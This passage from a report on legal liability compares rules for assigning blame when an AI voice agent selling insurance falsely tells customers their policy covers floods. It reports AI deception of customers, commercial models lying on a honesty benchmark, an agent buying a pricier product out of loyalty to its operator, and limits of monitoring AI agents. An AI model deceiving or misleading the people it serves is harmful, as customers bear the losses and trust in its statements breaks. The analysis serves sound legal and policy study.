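2. **Ask a sample of new customers what they think their policy covers.** This finds misunderstandings whether a person or software caused them.
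3. **Plant testers' phone numbers in the call lists.** A single call from an unknown company could expose the secret handover.
4. **Get the right to demand recordings, and run an automated checker on all of them.** People should review the calls it flags and a random sample of those it passes.
5. **Make about 30,000 test calls to the voice product that sells the most policies.** The insurer can spread the $90,000 cost over many sales, but should save this test for major new versions.
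6. **Pay for an independent audit of the reseller's product.** This is worth doing if several call centres use the same product, because one hidden fault could then mislead customers of all of them.

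## Proposed rules for assigning responsibility

Under current law, the flood customers' best claims are probably against the call centre, which can't pay $5 million. Their claims against the insurer, which can pay, are much weaker. Scholars and commentators have proposed several rules that would change who pays. To compare them, suppose the call centre has $200,000 in assets and the telemarketing firm has none.

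### The company that benefits answers

The most direct way to hold the insurer responsible is to make it answer for everything anyone does to sell its policies, however many contracts away they are. The argument for this rule is that the insurer keeps the premium from every sale, including those the voice agent won by lying. The insurer also decides how its policies reach customers, so it can limit the length of the chain. And if customers bear the losses from deception, the insurer gains by choosing a cheap seller over an honest one.

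In *Beyond Master-Servant*, Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue on economic grounds that exempting contractors from vicarious liability discourages organisations from controlling them, even where control would be an efficient way to make them careful. The exemption also encourages organisations to hire contractors too poor to pay damages.

For example, suppose the insurer can choose between two agencies. One makes its own calls and charges $1.3 million a year, and its callers' false promises cost customers $50,000 a year on average. The other subcontracts the calls and charges $1.2 million, but the false promises cost customers $500,000. If the insurer isn't liable, it saves $100,000 by choosing the second agency. If it has to pay for the false promises, it compares total costs of $1.35 million and $1.7 million, and chooses the first.

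Under this rule the insurer would pay the flood customers the full $5 million. With the liability caps in the earlier example, it would recover $1.2 million from the agency and bear the other $3.8 million.

The main objection, which underlies *Hossfeld*, is that a company shouldn't be responsible for strangers who sell its products without its consent. But an insurer decides whether to issue each policy, so nobody can complete a sale without it. A narrower rule could therefore make the insurer responsible only for sales it accepted. That would still be hard on an insurer that a contractor had deceived, though the insurer can spread the cost more easily than a customer can. For example, $5 million spread over 500,000 policies is $10 per policy.

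The rule may also depart less from existing law than it seems to. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) discusses large companies that rely on contractors, including banks that use independent call centres. It argues that the common account, in which companies escape liability by outsourcing, is incomplete.

### The deployer answers

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, want the law to treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. They argue that a company is liable for inaccuracies by the human writers it hires and is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If it could avoid responsibility by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with software.

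*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility, on the grounds that nobody is forced to use what software produces. For instance, a company that builds an AI agent on a language model doesn't have to act on the model's replies. In the insurer's case, though, the "owner" could be the reseller, which built the voice product, or the call centre, which licenses it.

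Schneier and Sanders's comparison works well for Air Canada and Google. In the insurer's chain, it makes the call centre responsible, because the call centre would have employed the human callers. The customers would then share its $200,000, or 4 cents for each dollar they lost.

Economists call a company like this "judgment proof", which *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines as being unable to pay in full the damages one owes. This hurts the people owed money and weakens the company's reason to be careful. Suppose the voice agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and that $50,000 of checks would cut the chance to 2%. The checks would reduce the expected loss from $500,000 to $100,000, so they are worth buying. But the call centre can lose no more than its $200,000, so the checks would reduce its own expected loss only from $20,000 to $4,000, a saving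 of $16,000 for $50,000 spent.

Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors. They see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that people can't trust. This is a good reply to a large company that complains about the cost, but it does little to address the call centre problem, because liability is least likely to drive out a firm that has little to lose. The rule would protect the flood customers only if a richer company or an insurance policy could cover what the deployer owed.

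### The party best placed to prevent the harm answers

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. If the law makes the cheapest cost avoider pay for the harm, that party has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

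Finding that party requires a comparison of what each measure costs and how much harm it prevents. The figures below are invented.

| Company | Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Checks the agent's instructions and brochure, and makes 300 test calls | $2,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,998,000 |
| Reseller | Adds a check of each answer against the policy | $30,000 | $4,000,000 | $3,970,000 |
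| Developer | Retrains the model to be more honest | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Insurer | Sends buyers the exclusions in plain words and starts cover only after they confirm | $50,000 | $4,500,000 | $4,450,000 |

The insurer's measure saves the most, although the call centre's costs the least. The insurer could take its measure without knowing who made the call, so on these figures it would pay the $5 million even though it had never heard of the voice agent. With a better check, the reseller might pay instead.

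Legislators could list duties in advance so that courts don't have to do this calculation in every case. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides such a list for AI agents that use a person's account on a digital platform, for example to shop or book travel. Its principle is that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The last column applies the list to the flood calls.

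| Party | Some of what it answers for | Closest match in the insurer's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agent's permission, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs | Reseller |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings | Call centre |
| Host platform | Careless basic security, unfair exclusion of certified agents | Insurer, if the voice agent uses its application system |
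| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews | None |

If the manager ordered the false promise, the call centre would pay. If the manager only set a sales target, the loss would probably fall on the reseller, because the account holder's duties on the list mostly concern deliberate misconduct. The list omits the agency and the telemarketing firm, although the telemarketing firm made the secret handover. Zhang and Xu didn't design the list for sales chains, and they say their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule.

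Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests considering both a company's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A court could look at whether the company had seen safety tests, whether it could change the agent, and how much money and expertise it had. This approach deals with the call centre's lack of money better than Calabresi's test does. It might favour making the insurer pay, although Kolt is writing about companies that design, operate or use AI agents, and the insurer could deny doing any of those.

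A company might try to avoid responsibility under either test by making itself badly placed to detect or prevent deception. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning about a similar weakness in agency law, where operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". An insurer that never looks at its cancellation figures could likewise plead that it had no chance to notice the deception. The tests should therefore consider what a company could have learned at reasonable cost, not just what it knew. Ignorance would then protect the insurer only if finding out would have cost too much.

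Kolt points out that if duties depend on expertise, so that specialised AI agents must meet a higher standard than general ones, rich developers may stop making the specialised ones. Poorer companies might then build insurance sales agents, for example, and build them less safely.

### Whether AI agents respond to incentives and monitoring

All these rules assume that a company made to pay can get better behaviour from its AI agent. Kolt doubts that the usual methods for managing human agents will work as well on software:

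- **Incentives.** A salesperson wants to earn a commission and keep a job. Software pursues whatever goal its designers give it, and may fail because it is incompetent, not because it is disloyal.
- **Monitoring.** AI agents can act too quickly and on too large a scale for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those can fail too.
- **Penalties.** A fine or a prison sentence means nothing to software that doesn't value money or freedom. Giving it money of its own to protect could create a conflict with the interests of the company it serves.

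The experiments on AI sellers partly support this. Warranties reduced deception in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, so AI agents can respond to a penalty that reduces something they have been told to maximise. A court's fine on the call centre would not change the voice agent's behaviour in this way unless someone changed its instructions. Incompetence doesn't explain the lies on KnownLieBench, because the test screened out ignorance.

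Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that it is a mistake to manage software as if it were a person. An AI agent acts on other systems through interfaces that can reject its requests. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a copy that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, but the credit card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's limit. The agent can't override that limit, whereas a human agent might ignore a spending instruction. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on people.

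They also rely on training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. This supports their argument less well in the flood case, because several commercial models lied to customers on KnownLieBench.

Most of their examples are purchases, where a false step has to pass through a payment system. When a voice agent falsely says "this policy covers floods", the statement goes straight to the customer over the phone. The insurer could still put a barrier after the call, such as an application system that doesn't start cover until the customer confirms a message about the exclusions. The voice agent couldn't bypass that system, but it could tell the customer to ignore the message.

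Good controls may also serve the wrong party. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an agent that finds a product at $425 but buys it at $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. They call this a problem of loyalty. The flood customers' position is worse, because the voice agent was never supposed to be loyal to them. If the call centre wants sales by any means, a more obedient agent will deceive them more reliably. Liability therefore has to give the companies a reason to use the controls for the customers' benefit.

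### All parties are jointly liable

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. According to Kolt, later work by Cobbe and colleagues suggests that companies may create the problem on purpose in AI supply chains.

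Under joint liability, each company that contributed to the harm owes the customers the full amount, and the companies then divide the loss among themselves. The justification is that the companies can see far more of the chain than a customer can, so they should bear the cost of working out who did what.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes developing structures for groups of AI agents similar to those in corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of dividing blame among its employees. The comparison is weaker for the insurer's chain because a firm has one pool of assets and managers who can give orders, while the six companies in the chain share neither.

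Suppose a court divides fault for the flood calls as follows. The call centre, the telemarketing firm and the reseller can't pay, so the other three cover their shares in proportion to their own. Leaving liability caps aside, the result would be:

| Company | Share of fault | Share of the $5 million | Finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 20% | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Sales agency | 10% | $500,000 | $1,250,000 |
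| Telemarketing firm | 25% | $1,250,000 | $0 |
| Call centre | 25% | $1,250,000 | $0 |
| Reseller | 10% | $500,000 | $0 |
| Developer | 10% | $500,000 | $1,250,000 |

The customers get all their money, but the developer pays $1.25 million over a contract that brought in $10,000 a year. It might respond by refusing to sell to small resellers. Supporters of joint liability can answer that someone has to cover the shares of companies that can't pay, and the customers did nothing to cause the harm. That argument is persuasive when the developer was at fault, but much less so if its share of the fault is tiny. A legislator might therefore make a company with less than, say, 15% of the fault pay only its own share. The agency and the developer would then pay $500,000 each, and the insurer would pay the remaining $4 million.

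#### How to divide the shares

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a formal method for dividing responsibility. It gives each party a score from 0 to 1 for its responsibility for each harmful event in a particular respect, which for the flood calls might be safety or honesty. With full records of what each component did, the scores can reflect what caused the harm. Without those records, the method can only identify the parties, so a court couldn't use it to divide the $5 million.

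*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) gives a formula for chains of AI agents. Each agent passes on some fraction of the control it receives and is accountable for the part it keeps. Applied to companies, suppose that the insurer passes 90% of control to the agency, the agency passes on 95% of what it receives, and the telemarketing firm passes on everything. Their shares would be:

- insurer: 1 − 0.9 = 10%, or $500,000
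- agency: 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 4.5%, or $225,000
- telemarketing firm: 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 1) = 0%
- call centre: 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 85.5%, or $4,275,000

(The published formula omits the part that the party at the top keeps. The shares add up to 100% only when that part is included.)

If responsibility were divided only by control, the telemarketing firm would owe nothing because it handed over all the work, even though it did so secretly. That would reward companies for giving up control. A fairer division would also count the decision to hand over the work and the failure to check who received it.

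### A presumption against the maker of the coordinating AI agent

Srinivasan argues that existing legal doctrines do not fit chains in which AI agents choose each other. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, but a coordinating agent picks other agents while it works. Employer-style liability requires that someone authorised the act. Joint liability for a shared wrong requires evidence of what each agent contributed, which usually doesn't exist. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't divide liability among several makers.

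Srinivasan therefore wants explicit rules for dividing liability, in addition to the mandatory handoff logs and agent identities described earlier. Srinivasan lists possible rules without choosing among them: joint liability, division by fault, and a presumption that the maker of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

The case for the presumption is that the maker designed how the agent selects others and can build in the logging, while a deceived customer can do neither. The presumption also gives the maker a reason to keep good logs, which it will need to defend itself.

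The presumption would matter in the insurer's case only if the voice agent consulted another AI agent, such as another supplier's quotation agent. The reseller built the voice agent, so it would initially be responsible for the $5 million. If its log showed that the quotation agent had replied "floods covered", responsibility could shift to that supplier. If the log showed the correct reply, "floods excluded", the reseller would have to find another explanation, such as an instruction from the call centre. Without a log, the reseller would remain responsible. It earns $40,000 a year from the call centre, so it might still be unable to pay the customers.

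A log may also fail to show who caused the harm. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside tool that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not the first agent's delegation. *Auditable Agents* describes tracing causes across such chains as largely an open problem. A maker could therefore lose because the evidence it needs is in another company's system. Srinivasan's mandatory logs would reduce that risk by requiring the other company to keep records too, but the logs would need to link each action to the request that led to it.

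*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of delegation where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority before the work continues. The paper proposes them because nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit agents many steps away.

The same idea could work for companies. Before handing over the calls, the telemarketing firm would have to guarantee the call centre's conduct or ask the insurer for permission. But a guarantee from a firm with no assets would be worthless, and a firm willing to hide the call centre might ignore the requirement. Stopping at every handoff would also remove much of the speed that makes AI agents useful, so the firebreaks would have to be limited to risky steps such as describing insurance cover.

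### Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the call centre would owe compensation for the false promise even if it had been careful. The customers wouldn't have to show what the manager knew or what the voice agent "intended". If the law also required the call centre to hold $5 million of insurance before using a voice agent for sales, its insurer would pay the customers and recover the cost through premiums from many call centres.

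Insurance can also restore the incentive to be careful that companies lose when they have too little money to pay damages. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't.

Using the earlier figures, if the provider can see whether the call centre has bought the $50,000 of checks, it can charge $100,000 for cover with them and $500,000 without. Buying them then saves the call centre $350,000 after the cost of the checks. If the provider can't tell, the premium is the same either way. The call centre no longer risks its own $200,000, so it has less reason to buy the checks than it had without insurance.

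Recorded calls and version histories could make it easier to see how much care was taken, although the makers may refuse to share their tests. The provider could refuse to cover any call centre that won't hand over its recordings.

Shavell also warns that these requirements may undesirably keep out companies with few assets. The call centre earns $150,000 a year from the work, and the checks and the cheaper premium would take all of it, so it would have to raise its prices or stop the work. If nobody would pay the higher price, stopping might be the right outcome, because the voice agent would cost more than it was worth once the harm was included. But insurers that can't judge AI risks may charge much more than the expected loss. At a premium of $250,000, some call centres would close even though their work was worth more than the harm it caused.

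For the flood customers to get their money, the cover would have to pay them even if the manager had lied deliberately. The provider could then seek repayment from the manager. Someone would also have to catch call centres with no insurance. The law could forbid insurers to issue a policy unless the application includes the caller's insurance certificate, which would give the insurer a reason to find out who is selling its policies. It could also create a fund for victims of uninsured callers, which would protect customers if that requirement failed.

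### How the rules compare

The table assumes that each rule applies alone. "Ignorance" means not finding out who sells the policies or what they say.

| Rule | Compensation | Prevention | Fairness to parties that could not have known | Incentive to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that benefits | Good, because the insurer can pay | Good, because it can demand checks and refuse sales | Poor for an insurer that a contractor deceived | Low |
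| Deployer | Poor if the call centre has few assets | Weak for a firm with little to lose | Good for the other companies | High for the companies above the call centre |
| Party best placed to prevent harm | Depends on whom the court chooses | Good if the duties are clear in advance | Good | Low if courts ask what a company could have learned, high if they ask only what it knew |
| Joint liability | Good if at least one liable company can pay | Mixed, because each may leave the checks to others | Poor for companies with a small share of fault | Low for companies that the rule covers |
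| Presumption against the coordinating agent's maker | Limited by the maker's assets | Good for handoffs between AI agents, little effect on those between companies | Mixed, because the maker may lack the evidence to clear itself | Low for the maker, unchanged for the insurer |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Good if the call centre is insured | Good if the provider can observe care, poor if it can't | Mixed, because a careful call centre still pays premiums | Low for the call centre, high for the insurer unless it must check certificates |
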